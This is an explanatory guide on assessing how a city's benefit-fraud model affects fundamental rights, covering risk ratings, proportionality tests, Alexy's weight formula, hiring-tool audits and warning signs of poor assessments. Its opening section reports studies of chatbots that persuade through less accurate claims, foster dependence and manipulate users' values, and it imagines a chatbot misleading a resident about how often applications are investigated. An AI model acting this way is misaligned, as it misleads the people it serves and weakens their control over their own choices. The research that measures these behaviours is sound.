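Suppose the city adds a chatbot that answers residents' questions about the benefit. Unlike a flag, which is a single event, a chatbot can influence someone over weeks of conversation. Pettit's definition of interference includes manipulating how a person understands an option. If the chatbot told a resident entitled to the benefit that applications usually lead to an investigation, when only 9 percent do, it would interfere with her choice even though she could still apply.

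*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to 19 language models about politics. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make its claims less accurate. The study mainly measured how far people changed their minds, which doesn't distinguish those who heard a good argument from those the model misled. The accuracy checks help, but a model can also manipulate people with true statements.

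*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) studied dependence by following 981 people for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the type of conversation. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day reported more loneliness and emotional dependence. But they chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more.

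*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon et al., 2025) grades AI assistants' responses to simulated requests on six behaviours that support users' agency, including asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to the user and not manipulating the user's values. Support was low to moderate overall. Anthropic's models had the highest total score but the lowest score for avoiding value manipulation, which is a good reason not to rely on a total score. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the benchmark's categories are now more useful to the city than its rankings.

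*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to disempower the user, for instance by distorting their view of reality. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential. A city that relied on satisfaction scores could therefore mistake a loss of agency for good service.

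These studies provide little evidence about what people can still do without the assistant after a year of using it. The city could find out by asking some regular users to explain their options a month later, without the chatbot. None of the four studies measures unchecked power either. If the supplier can change the chatbot's instructions without the city's approval, residents depend on the supplier's goodwill even while every answer is helpful. The city can check whether the contract allows such changes and count the changes in the log that it didn't approve.

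### Whether freedom can be measured at all

A sceptic could still deny that these indicators measure freedom. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, offers no formula for when a person has an adequate set of options, and argues that the conditions are more demanding than people usually suppose. Counting options doesn't work well because, as Pettit notes, two ways of doing something are not separate options if the difference between them doesn't matter to the person. An applicant who can object by letter or by email has one option, unless the difference matters to her because she has no internet access. Berlin writes that where to draw the line between private life and public authority is a matter "of argument, indeed of haggling".

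The city can discover that an applicant lacks something freedom requires, even though the sceptic is right that no number can express how free she is. Raz regards each of his three conditions as necessary. If an applicant can't understand what the city wants from her, has no other way to pay the rent, or depends on an official whom nobody can overrule, one condition isn't met, however well she does on the other two. Assessors can check all three without agreeing on a complete theory of freedom.

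"Appropriate" abilities and an "adequate" range are arguably as vague as freedom itself. The vagueness matters for borderline cases, such as an applicant who could borrow from a sister she dislikes, but not for someone with no savings, no relatives and an eviction notice. For borderline cases, the council has to set a threshold and give its reasons, as it does for the letters.

Meeting every condition the city has listed doesn't prove that people are free, because the list may be incomplete. An applicant might understand the letter, have savings and win her appeal, yet still organise her life around avoiding attention, perhaps turning down a short job because a change of income might raise her score. The city would find this out only by asking her, so its form should have room for answers that fit none of the indicators. Where the checks find nothing wrong, the accurate entry is "no failure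 found" rather than "applicants are free".

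## Grading harms and deciding whether they are justified

The city now has findings of very different kinds. Among applicants whose papers are in order, those in group B are about twice as likely as those in group A to wait needlessly. Only 8 percent of wrongly flagged applicants get a remedy before the investigation ends. Some employers learn from a phone call that an employee has claimed a benefit. The council must decide whether the city may use the model anyway, so it needs to know how serious each finding is and whether the reasons for using the model are good enough.

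These two questions should stay apart, so a good reason for holding up a payment shouldn't lower the grade of the harm.

### Rating each right on its own

Mantelero wrote his note of May 2026 for the European Commission's research directorate, to help researchers who apply for EU funding. It is advice, not official EU guidance. According to Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, the assessor rates each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, and doesn't convert the ratings into a number or average them across rights. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, had already explained how to arrive at a rating:

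1. **Likelihood** combines the probability that the harm occurs with exposure, meaning how many of the people concerned it could reach.
2. **Severity** combines the gravity of the harm with the effort it takes to overcome and reverse it.
3. **The overall rating** combines likelihood with severity.

For each combination, the assessor looks up the result in a four-by-four table that contains only words. The city might write the third table like this:

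| | Likelihood low | Likelihood medium | Likelihood high | Likelihood very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Severity low** | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| **Severity medium** | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| **Severity high** | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| **Severity very high** | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |

The rating in every cell is a value judgement. If the city wrote "low" in the bottom left corner, it could disregard an improbable catastrophe. If it wrote "high" there, a safeguard that made the catastrophe much less likely might not improve the rating.

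With this table, four of the city's findings could come out as follows:

| Right, and who is affected | Likelihood | Severity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of income: flagged tenants without savings | Medium (certain to happen, reaches few applicants) | Very high (arrears, and an eviction is hard to undo) | High |
| Non-discrimination: group B applicants with correct papers | Medium (certain to happen, reaches one in ten) | High (needless suspicion, partly reparable) | High |
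| Privacy: applicants whose employer gets a call | Low (investigators seldom phone) | High (moderately grave, impossible to undo) | Medium |
| Effective remedy: wrongly flagged applicants | Medium (certain to happen, reaches few applicants) | Medium (grave, but a better letter would help) | Medium |

Exposure is the weakest part of this rating because it depends on whom the assessor counts. The 250 flagged applicants who can't cover their rent are 2.5 percent of all applicants. If only 1,000 applicants have no savings, the same 250 people are a quarter of that group. An assessor who compared them with that group could reasonably raise exposure to medium and likelihood to high, which would make the overall rating very high. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) defines exposure as the proportion of a group that a system harms. Its example is a model that allocates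 public benefits, to which people of low socio-economic status may be highly exposed. The city should likewise measure exposure within the group that would suffer most.

The method also discards information, because it reduces the 256 possible combinations of four factors with four levels each to only four overall ratings. A harm that is certain to reach a few people can get the same likelihood as one that would reach everybody but will probably never happen, such as a leak of all 10,000 files. The council should therefore see the factors as well as the overall rating.

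### The Catalan model

Catalonia's data protection authority (APDCAT) uses the same approach. Mantelero led the working group behind its model, and in an interview with him, APDCAT describes the four levels as a "descriptive rather than mathematical formulation". The assessor describes the system and identifies the risks, then estimates the impact on each right, then chooses measures to reduce it. APDCAT wants the impact estimated both before and after the measures, so that readers can see what the measures are supposed to achieve. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, which combines data protection and fundamental rights, has separate tables for probability, exposure, gravity and effort, and for each combination of them.

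In October 2026 the authority released free software that takes an organisation through these steps. According to *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026), the user gives each affected right four ratings, enters the measures and gets a recalculated "residual" risk. The program runs on the user's own computer and exports a report.

If the city entered an advance payment for everyone under investigation, the likelihood of arrears might fall from medium to low and the overall rating for income from high to medium. But the software can't determine whether the advances will arrive on time, and the authority points out that the results depend on what the organisation enters. The city should therefore treat the second rating as a forecast and compare it with its records after a few months.

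### Why an average misleads

Suppose an assessor turns the levels into numbers, from 1 for low to 4 for very high. A system with four rights rated 1, 1, 1 and 4 averages 1.75. A system with all four rated 2 averages 2 and looks worse, although only the first does very serious harm to anyone.

The numbers are also arbitrary. The four levels have an order, but nothing fixes the distances between them, so an assessor could just as well number them 1, 2, 3 and 10. The first system would then average 3.25 and the second would still average 2, which reverses the ranking. Comparing systems by their highest rating avoids this problem, because "very high" is worse than "medium" whatever numbers are used.

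An assessor can also lower an average by adding irrelevant rights. If the city added six to its assessment of the first system, each rated 1, the average would fall from 1.75 to 1.3.

None of this applies to real quantities. Six weeks is twice as long as three, so the city may add up weeks of waiting and average them. It should still show how the waits are distributed.

The AI Ethics Impact Group, which developed the VCIO model, faced the same choice when it designed a label for AI systems, like the energy label on a refrigerator. The label gives each of six values a letter from A to G. Averaging the answers would let a good one make up for a bad one, as with school marks. The group preferred the way authorities rate water, where too much phosphate lowers the rating whatever the salt level. A system gets a B for transparency only if every indicator reaches the minimum for a B. One drawback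 is that a supplier gains nothing by improving an indicator that is already above the minimum, so the group suggests adding a plus sign for better results.

The letter ratings describe a system regardless of its use. A separate risk matrix determines which ratings a use requires, based on the intensity of the potential harm and how far people depend on the decision. Dependence is greater if no human filters the output, if people can't switch to another system, and if they can't get a decision corrected. Class 0 needs no rating, and nobody should use AI in class 4. For the classes in between, a regulator might set minimum ratings, such as a B for every value in class 2.

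Residents can't take their claims to another benefits office, and few get a wrong flag corrected in time, so the city's model would rank high on dependence. It might even belong in class 3, which includes systems that people don't know about, because the city's letters don't mention the model. In that class, the group would allow only algorithms that people can understand.

The group also rejects multiplying damage by probability, because this could give a likely but trivial harm, such as getting wet in a storm without an umbrella, the same risk score as an unlikely catastrophe, such as a nuclear accident.

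### The case for scores

A profile of separate ratings is harder to use than a single score. Someone reviewing 50 systems needs to know where to start, and a rule such as "high-scoring systems need an outside reviewer" works only with a set threshold. Without a threshold, each department can argue that its own case is special.

Canada's federal departments use points to grade a system's risk. In the current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points in total. A system's share of those points places it in one of four levels, with boundaries at 25, 50 and 75 percent. The level determines which safeguards the department must adopt, including the type of peer review and how much people must be involved in the decisions. Departments must also publish their results.

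Harm to people accounts for little more than a third of the score. The questions about the decision and its impact carry only 60 of the 169 points, and those about data carry 55. A system with the worst possible answers on decision and impact, and no points for anything else, would score 36 percent and count as "moderate impact", though few real systems would have such a profile.

Safeguards can also reduce the score. Another 41 questions cover safeguards and are worth up to 77 points. A department that gets at least 80 percent of these points, which means 62 or more, may deduct 15 percent from its risk score. A system with 95 risk points and 61 safeguard points scores 56 percent, which puts it in Level III. One more safeguard point would allow the deduction, lowering the score to 48 percent and moving the system to Level II.

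Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. On the risk questions, a city that never investigated a possible harm could therefore get a better score than one that looked and found it. It would be safer to assign the highest score until somebody has checked.

The level determines which requirements apply to a system. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system that helps manage the workload of employment insurance claims record a score of 30 points on an older version of the questionnaire. This put the system in Level I, for which the form lists no peer review, gender-based analysis or notice. That may have been appropriate, but a similar system that delayed people's income could also be exempt from these requirements if its score were low enough.

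Scoring each right separately prevents one right from compensating for another, but the score for a single right can still average different aspects of a harm. FRIAct, a method from MediaLaws (2025), scores the severity and probability of the effect on each right in the EU Charter, and combines these scores with a questionnaire. In an example for a lending system, also from MediaLaws (2025), the effect on human dignity gets 10 for intensity, 2 for the effort of remediation and 6 for severity. Severity is the average of intensity and effort in all nine rows, so an extreme harm that is easy to repair can score the same as a moderate harm that takes moderate effort to repair.

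In HUDERIA, the Council of Europe wants assessors to consider the scale, scope, reversibility and probability of each harm, but lets them choose whether to combine these using numbers, a matrix or rules. The method they choose may take account of grave harm to a few people as well as slight harm to many. This flexibility lets a small city keep its assessment simple, though two cities could then rate the same model differently.

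The city can set automatic triggers without using points. It could require a council vote on any system rated "high" for any right, and prohibit anyone from switching on a system rated "very high" for any right. These rules would serve most of the purposes of a score. They can't rank two systems when each is worse for a different right, but a single score would only hide the choice between those rights.

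### The legal test and ECP's questions

A harm with a high rating can still be justified, but the city needs a strong justification for it. Mantelero balances interests only after the rating, and he doesn't let a gain for one right cancel a loss for another. Otherwise an official could report that the model has little effect on income because it protects the public budget.

ECP's weighing step deals with proportion to the goal, less drastic means, remaining risks and later use.

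European courts cover the first two of these with the test of proportionality. Under Article 52 of the EU Charter, a limitation of a right needs a basis in law, must respect the essence of the right and must be proportionate. The usual test has four steps:

1. **Legitimate aim.** The measure pursues something a public authority may pursue.
2. **Suitability.** It helps to achieve that aim.
3. **Necessity.** No milder measure would achieve the aim equally well.
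4. **Proportionality in the narrow sense.** The gain justifies the interference.

ECP puts proportion first, but courts leave it until last, which is better for an assessor because judging proportion is the hardest step and the city can skip it if a milder measure would be enough.

The city aims to pay the right amount to the people entitled to it. That is a legitimate aim, but discouraging them from applying would not be, even if it saved money.

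To test suitability and necessity, the city needs to compare the model with an alternative. The simplest is to check 900 applications at random. Since 6 percent of all claims are wrong, a random check would find about 54 wrong claims, while the model finds 360.

| Way of choosing 900 applications, with payment on hold | Wrong claims found | Correct claims delayed, group A | Correct claims delayed, group B | Correct claims delayed, total |
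|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 360 | 360 | 180 | 540 |
| Random selection | 54 | 684 | 162 | 846 |

The model is clearly suitable. Random selection would have to cover 6,000 applications to find as many wrong claims, so it is not a milder way of achieving the same result. But among applicants, only group A benefits from the model. It has 324 fewer needless delays than under random selection, while group B has 18 more. A council that saw only the totals would think the model was better for everyone.

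The more promising alternative is to keep the model and pay people during the investigation. Suppose the city overpays an average of €50 a week on each wrong claim. Six weeks of overpayments on 360 wrong claims would cost €108,000. If the city recovered two thirds of that, it would lose €36,000 a year and spare 540 people a total of 3,240 weeks of needless waiting, at about €11 per week of waiting avoided. If the wrong claims would otherwise have run for a year, the model would still save €900,000 instead of €936,000.

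The city's lawyer could object that this alternative isn't equally effective, because it costs more. But if any extra cost ruled out an alternative, nearly all would fail, since protecting people usually costs something. If cost were ignored, public bodies would have to adopt a milder measure however expensive it was. A reasonable approach is to disregard a small difference in cost and leave a large one for the weighing. The model itself passes the test of necessity, but the hold on payments probably fails it, because the difference in cost is about 4 percent of the savings.

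In a related case, the District Court of The Hague ruled in February 2020 on SyRI, a Dutch government system that linked data from many agencies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life, because the system was too opaque and too hard to verify for the law to strike a fair balance. A city that can't explain its model may therefore fail at the last step even if the model finds a great deal of fraud.

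### Alexy's weight formula

The last step is the one that critics find most arbitrary. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy tried to give it a structure with his weight formula. It compares the principle with which a measure interferes (1) with the principle that the measure serves (2):

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

- **I₁** is the intensity of the interference. **I₂** is the importance of what would be lost without the measure. Each is light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4).
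- **A₁** and **A₂** are the abstract weights of the two principles, apart from the case at hand. Life, for instance, has more abstract weight than property. If the two are equal, they cancel out.
- **R₁** and **R₂** express how reliable the factual assumptions on each side are. They can be certain (1), plausible (½) or not evidently false (¼).

The interference is unjustified if W is greater than 1 and justified if W is less than 1. If W is exactly 1, there is a stalemate, and Alexy leaves the choice to the legislature. To show how he grades intensity, Alexy calls a duty to print health warnings on cigarette packets a light interference with the tobacco trade and a complete ban on tobacco a serious one.

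In the benefits example, the two principles are security of income and the proper use of public money. Suppose they have the same abstract weight. The assessor grades the hold on payments as serious and certain, because last year's records show what it does to tenants. The benefit is moderate and only plausible, because nobody has yet confirmed the savings. This gives

W = (4 × 1) / (2 × ½) = 4

so the city shouldn't hold the payments. Another official grades the interference as moderate, because applicants get the money eventually, and considers the savings certain after a year of use. Now

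W = (2 × 1) / (2 × 1) = 1

and the case against the hold has turned into a stalemate.

The official made two changes, and each halved the result. Raising the reliability of the savings is legitimate if the year's accounts support it. Regrading the interference has no such support, because nothing happened to make the wait easier. An assessor can't use the formula to decide which grade is right, but can use it to find where the two officials disagree. The council can then ask a tenant what the wait was like.

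Stalemates are common with such a coarse scale. When the abstract weights are equal, 19 of the 81 possible combinations of grades, nearly a quarter, give exactly 1.

As with averages, the result can depend on which numbers are chosen. On Alexy's scale, a serious interference that is only plausible, weighed against a moderate benefit that is certain, gives (4 × ½)/(2 × 1) = 1, a stalemate. If "serious" counted as 3 instead of 4, the result would be 0.75 and the interference would be justified. Alexy chose numbers that double because he thinks resistance to an interference grows faster as the interference becomes more intense. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that each grade should count exactly twice as much as the one below it. He also regards the numbers as a way to show the structure of an argument whose premises are still judgements in words, which is the safest way to use them.

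R₁ poses a more practical danger. If the city never examined what the hold does to tenants, an assessor might rate the evidence for a serious harm as only "not evidently false". Against a moderate and certain benefit, W would be (4 × ¼)/(2 × 1) = ½, and the hold would count as justified because the city hadn't investigated the harm. Alexy partly guards against this by also requiring greater certainty about the facts that support a weightier interference. A city could go further and refuse to discount harms that it could have investigated but didn't.

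### Whether values can be weighed at all

Some critics reject the idea of weighing harms against benefits. Antonin Scalia, a judge on the US Supreme Court, wrote in 1988 that balancing some interests was like judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". An eviction and a sum of public money have no common unit, so these critics think any result only reflects the preferences of whoever does the weighing.

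Raz defines the problem more exactly. Two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. One sign of this is that slightly improving one option doesn't make it better than the other. Suppose the council can't decide between sparing 50 people a needless wait and saving €100,000. If the two were equally good, saving another €100 would make saving the money the better option. It probably wouldn't, so the two are not equally good, and calculation won't reveal the correct choice.

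One reply is that people can compare things without a common unit. The philosopher Ruth Chang points out that an outstanding example of one value can clearly beat a trivial example of another. We can tell that saving €500 a year doesn't justify 20 evictions without knowing what an eviction is worth in euros. She also argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal.

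Alexy replies that the assessor compares how serious a loss is for one constitutional principle with how serious a loss is for another, rather than weeks with euros, and that the constitution supplies the common point of view. This helps a court more than a city, because courts have decades of decisions about what counts as serious, while the benefits office may be the first to grade a six-week hold. Part of the problem also remains, because "serious" has to mean the same thing for income as for public money.

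Other critics, such as Jürgen Habermas, have argued that rights lose their special force once a court may trade them against policy goals. The Charter partly addresses this objection by ruling out any measure that violates the essence of a right, before any weighing starts. Banning weighing for lesser interferences would be impractical, because the city couldn't investigate anyone if each applicant's privacy were absolute.

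The objection seems to hold for close cases but not for lopsided ones. The city therefore has good reason to change the system until the case is no longer close. If it pays people during the investigation, the interference with their income falls from serious to light because their lives have changed. If the savings are certain, W is then (1 × 1)/(2 × 1) = ½. An official who only relabels the hold as moderate reaches a stalemate at best.

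### Remaining risks and later use

Even if people are paid during investigations, they are still under suspicion, and an investigator may still phone their employer. ECP would have the organisation decide which of these remaining risks are acceptable. But the benefits office accepts them on behalf of people who get nothing in return, so the decision should name those people and give them a way to object.

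The Council of Europe ranks avoiding a harm first, then reducing it, then restoring people to their earlier situation, and then compensating them. Asking for payslips instead of phoning the employer avoids a harm, while a prompt letter with reasons reduces one. If a payment is late anyway, the city could restore the tenant's position by paying the landlord the arrears before an eviction. Compensation comes last because money paid after an eviction doesn't return the home.

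ECP's question about later use is easy to neglect because the answer lies outside the current project. A score that the city built to check benefit claims could later help select tenants for social housing, where a wrong score might deny somebody a home. None of the comparisons above would support that use. The simplest protection is to write the permitted purpose into the council's decision and require a new assessment for any other use.

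### When the answer should be no

An assessment that can't end in a refusal is only a description. The city should not deploy the model if any of the following is true:

- The law prohibits the use, provides no basis for it, or protects the essence of a right that the model would violate.
- The model hardly serves its aim better than what the city already does.
- A milder measure would work about as well.
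- A "very high" rating remains after every feasible safeguard.
- The weighing goes against the model, or ends in a stalemate that the elected council hasn't resolved.
- The city can't find out whether a serious harm occurs.

The last of these need not be harsh on new systems. They have no record, but a trial without consequences for applicants will usually supply one. If a trial couldn't reveal the harm, the city would have no way to notice it after launch either.

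Once the city has signed a contract and trained its staff, stopping looks wasteful. The Council of Europe therefore puts its "zero questions" near the start and suggests returning to them when the safeguards are known. These questions include whether existing methods would solve the problem better and whether the city has the staff to manage the risks. Mantelero also considers alternatives to AI at the beginning and at the end.

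Refusing to deploy an AI system can also do harm, as it did when Amsterdam went back to relying on its biased caseworkers. The council should therefore see the same figures for selection by hand as for the AI system.

Based on the figures above, the city should not deploy the model with a hold on payments. A version that pays people during the investigation is much easier to justify, but applicants in group B with correct papers would still be investigated about twice as often as those in group A. The clearer form and the help at the counter might remove that gap. If the council wants to start using the model before the gap is removed, it should state in its decision that it accepts the gap, why it does so, and when the permission expires.

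## How to tell a good assessment from a poor one

Before the council votes on the benefits model, it has to judge how good the assessment is. Councillors can't repeat months of work, so it helps them to know where assessments usually go wrong.

### What organisations look at

The 2025 report on high-risk AI by FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, draws on 38 interviews from summer 2024 to early 2025. The respondents worked on asylum, education, employment, law enforcement or public benefits in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Twenty-six of them developed or used AI systems, and the other 12 were experts.

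Without a structured method, the developers and users generally thought of privacy and data protection, often of discrimination, and sometimes of people's ability to get a remedy. They tended to miss the right closest to their own work. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. In public benefits, five of the eight developers and users brought up discrimination unprompted, and five brought up privacy or data protection. None mentioned the right to social security and social assistance, though one mentioned that people might lose income.

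Respondents relied heavily on human oversight to reduce risks. It was usually unclear why they had chosen a measure or whether anyone had tested it. One employer had measured gender and age bias in its system, which raised awareness but led to no new process or policy. A deployer in education told parents in a letter that the AI's analyses were "completely objective".

FRA concluded that self-assessment works only alongside oversight by independent bodies with enough resources and expertise. It attributed the weak assessments partly to a lack of precedents and knowledge. The interviews can't show how common each failing is, because the sample was small and the AI Act's duties did not yet apply. But they suggest that a reviewer can start with a quick check of whether the assessment mentions the right that the service exists to fulfil, which in the benefits example is the right to an income.

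### Whether the instruments help

A good assessment needs safeguards that a better form alone can't provide. *Putting AI ethics to work* (Ayling and Chapman, 2021) compared the AI ethics tools of the time with older kinds of assessment and audit. Environmental impact assessments came to include public consultation. Financial auditors work independently of the managers they check, treat the evidence sceptically, run their own tests and can be liable for the result. An organisation that fills in a checklist about itself has none of these safeguards.

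Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (*Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template*, 2024) developed a form with 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts from a large technology company. They completed it for an app that monitors employees' behaviour in meetings, then asked 13 professionals to rate the report. Average ratings for completeness, breadth and adaptability ranged from 3.87 to 4.12 out of 5, and the raters found it broader and more complete than a report with the usual structure. These results show that the raters found the report informative, but not that it was accurate or helped employees.

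Bogucka and colleagues describe a 2023 classroom study by Johnson and Heidari, in which students played roles in an organisation and worked with three existing templates. The templates influenced how the students saw the risks of AI and who they thought was responsible for harm. This is encouraging, but the students had no launch date to meet, unlike people deploying a real system.

The most realistic test took place in Dutch government. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports on 15 pilots of a questionnaire on fundamental rights and algorithms. Groups of 3 to 20 people worked through it with a moderator, normally in about five hours. Sceptical participants were positively surprised, and one said that the sessions had exposed problems beyond the project itself. But several organisations couldn't tell when they had answered a question adequately, because the questionnaire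 has no rule for this. There was also concern that people would treat it as a "checkbox" and write whatever was required.

The organisations had volunteered, and Utrecht University had developed the questionnaire and helped run the pilots. Like the other studies, this one did not measure whether fewer people came to harm once the systems were in use.

### When the law requires an audit

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, prohibits employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

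For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audit results. By early November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 percent of the 500 largest American companies. Of the 25 reports they found for 2023, only 13 were followed by another in 2024.

These counts don't give a compliance rate. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. An employer without a published audit may be breaking the law or may have concluded that it doesn't apply. Similarly, a list of Canada's published federal assessments doesn't show how many systems should have had one.

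The latest official figures on the hiring law come from an audit of its enforcement by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews, as reported in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had flagged one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations in the same group, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The city agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports. (DCI itself sells such audits.)

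In 2023 the Comptroller advised New York City on how its agencies should govern their use of AI. By August 2026 the city had only partly followed that advice, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

Even audits that met the legal requirements could be uninformative. Gerchick and colleagues found one that used randomly generated numbers as applicants' scores. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, which can change the result. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's rate is 0.8 of the men's, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule. But suppose there were also 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all of them were women who failed to advance, the women's rate would be 40/150, or 27 percent, and the ratio would fall to 0.53. If all were women who advanced, the ratio would be 1.2.

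Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the audits that disclosed how much data was missing. In the worst case, 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8. That case is unlikely, and the figure drops to 28 percent if the missing applicants were distributed across groups in the same proportions as the others.

### Whether two assessors reach the same result

If an assessment's result depends mainly on who carried it out, the council can't rely on it. There are signs of this problem. When the city and the state reviewed the same 32 companies, the city found 1 problem and the state found at least 17. Some of FRA's respondents disagreed about whether the same system was high-risk. In the Dutch pilots, most organisations thought some questions were unclear enough for people to interpret them differently.

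Auditors can apply even a simple formula differently. New York's rules define the impact ratio as a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, so it can't exceed 1. Yet 54 percent of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

A city can measure how much an assessment depends on the assessor by having two teams assess the same system separately. Suppose each team reviews the same 40 possible harms and marks 9 as unacceptable. They agree that 4 are unacceptable and 26 are acceptable, so they agree on 30 of the 40. This is only about 4 more than if each team had picked 9 harms at random. A more useful comparison is limited to the 14 harms that at least one team marked as unacceptable, of which both teams marked only 4. The council should ask to see the other 10, because those are the harms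 on which the result depends on the assessor.

Language models make it harder to judge an assessment by its appearance. A model given only the questionnaire and the supplier's brochure can write a fluent answer to every question, so a complete form is weak evidence that anyone investigated anything. Running the model twice wouldn't help much, because both drafts may miss the same things. It is better to pick three factual statements from the document and ask for the records behind them. An AI service might still catch omissions, much as a model can suggest overlooked stakeholders. One deployer told FRA that the EU could offer a service that interviews people, analyses their answers and provides an assessment.

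### Six warning signs

A reviewer with an hour to spare can look for six common weaknesses:

| Warning sign | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| The document names no affected group more specific than "residents" or "users" | Who would be worst off, and how many of them are there? |
| It copies values from a code without a criterion | What result would have counted as a violation? |
| Its indicators concern only documents and procedures | Which figure would get worse if applicants were worse off? |
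| It considers no alternative | What would happen without the system, or with a milder version? |
| No finding changed the design | What is different from the first plan? |
| It has no date for review | Who will check again, when, and can they stop the system? |

All six appear in this invented passage from the city's assessment:

> The system respects equality, privacy and human dignity, in line with the city's code of ethics. It does not use nationality. All staff have completed training, and a privacy statement is on the website. An investigator reviews every flagged application, so people remain in control. The impact on residents is low.

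Everything in the assessment except the last sentence could be roughly true. But it mentions nobody outside the city's staff except "residents", and it includes no result that could have led to a different conclusion. The training and the privacy statement would be the same whether applicants waited two weeks or eight. It also presents the investigator's review as a safeguard without mentioning that payment stops before the review.

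Using the figures from earlier sections, the city could write this instead:

> Last year the model flagged 900 of 10,000 applications, but 540 of the flagged applications were correct. Flagged applicants waited six weeks longer for their money, and 250 of them could not cover their rent. Our criterion for equality is that applicants with correct papers are equally likely to be flagged whatever their nationality. The model fails this criterion because it flags 4.7 percent of nationals with correct papers and 10 percent of others. We considered choosing 900 files at random, but this would find 54 wrong claims instead of 360. We have decided instead to pay people during the investigation, which would cost about €36,000 a year, and investigators will ask for payslips instead of phoning employers. The gap between the groups remains. Permission to use the model ends after twelve months. Two months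 before that, the head of benefits will report both rates and the number of late payments to the council, which will decide whether to renew the permission.

The new version is less flattering and easier to criticize. A councillor could argue that the gap is too wide or that twelve months is too long, which nobody could have argued about the first version.

A single warning sign doesn't prove that an assessment is bad. An assessment may lead to no changes because the system only sorts the city's internal mail, or because careful designers fixed the problems before the assessment began. Those designers can usually describe an earlier version and what was wrong with it.

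Officials can also learn to avoid the signs of a poor assessment without improving anything. The easiest way is to compare the model only with an alternative that is sure to perform worse, such as random selection. The reviewer should therefore ask which alternative the applicants themselves would have proposed. Most would probably have suggested that their payments continue. In *Impact Matters!*, Züger, State and Winter (2026) similarly call on projects that claim to serve the public interest to explain publicly why their AI outperforms the alternatives.

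### Publication and independent review

Publishing an assessment lets people outside the organisation find what its authors missed. In the EU, deployers will have to enter a summary of their fundamental rights impact assessment in a public database, with exceptions for fields such as law enforcement and migration. A summary may not be enough, because even the flawed passage above would be acceptable as one.

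The New York audits show how publication can fail. Employers posted them in different places and formats, and some employers or auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection, a standard machine-readable format and a requirement to keep earlier versions. Earlier versions would let residents see whether the city had quietly relaxed its threshold from 90 to 80 percent.

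Officials may write less frankly if the full assessment is published, and people could use details of the model to avoid detection. These are good reasons to withhold the exact weights of the model's inputs, but not to withhold the number of people it wrongly flags. The city can put sensitive details in a confidential annex and give an independent reviewer access to it.

A reviewer's independence depends on who chooses and pays them, what they can see, and whether they can publish an unfavourable result. One New York auditor judged whether tools had "passed" its standards even when demographic data were missing for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Perhaps all the tools were good, or perhaps clients with bad results didn't publish them. The council could avoid some of this doubt by appointing the reviewer itself and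 agreeing in advance to publish the review.

Canadian federal departments consult at least one outside expert for systems at risk levels 2 and 3, and at least two at level 4, according to guidance from the Government of Canada (2025). The guidance strongly recommends several experts at every level.

A review before launch can only cover what a system is expected to do, so Züger and colleagues designed their audit for systems already in use. Outsiders interview the project's members about its goals, data and effects, and rate the answers in a form the public can discuss. In the benefits example, the city could also interview flagged applicants, who know things about the six-week wait that the project team doesn't.

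### When to reopen an assessment

An assessment describes one version of a system in one set of circumstances. Canada's Treasury Board Secretariat requires departments to review and update their published assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for a new assessment when a system is significantly modified. It lists security patches and a simple move to another host separately from significant modifications, and a city could reasonably exempt such minor changes too.

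For the benefits model, the following events should reopen the assessment:

- **A new purpose or group.** Another department wants to use the scores, or the city extends the model to a second benefit.
- **A change to the model.** The supplier retrains it, adds an input or moves the cut-off for a flag.
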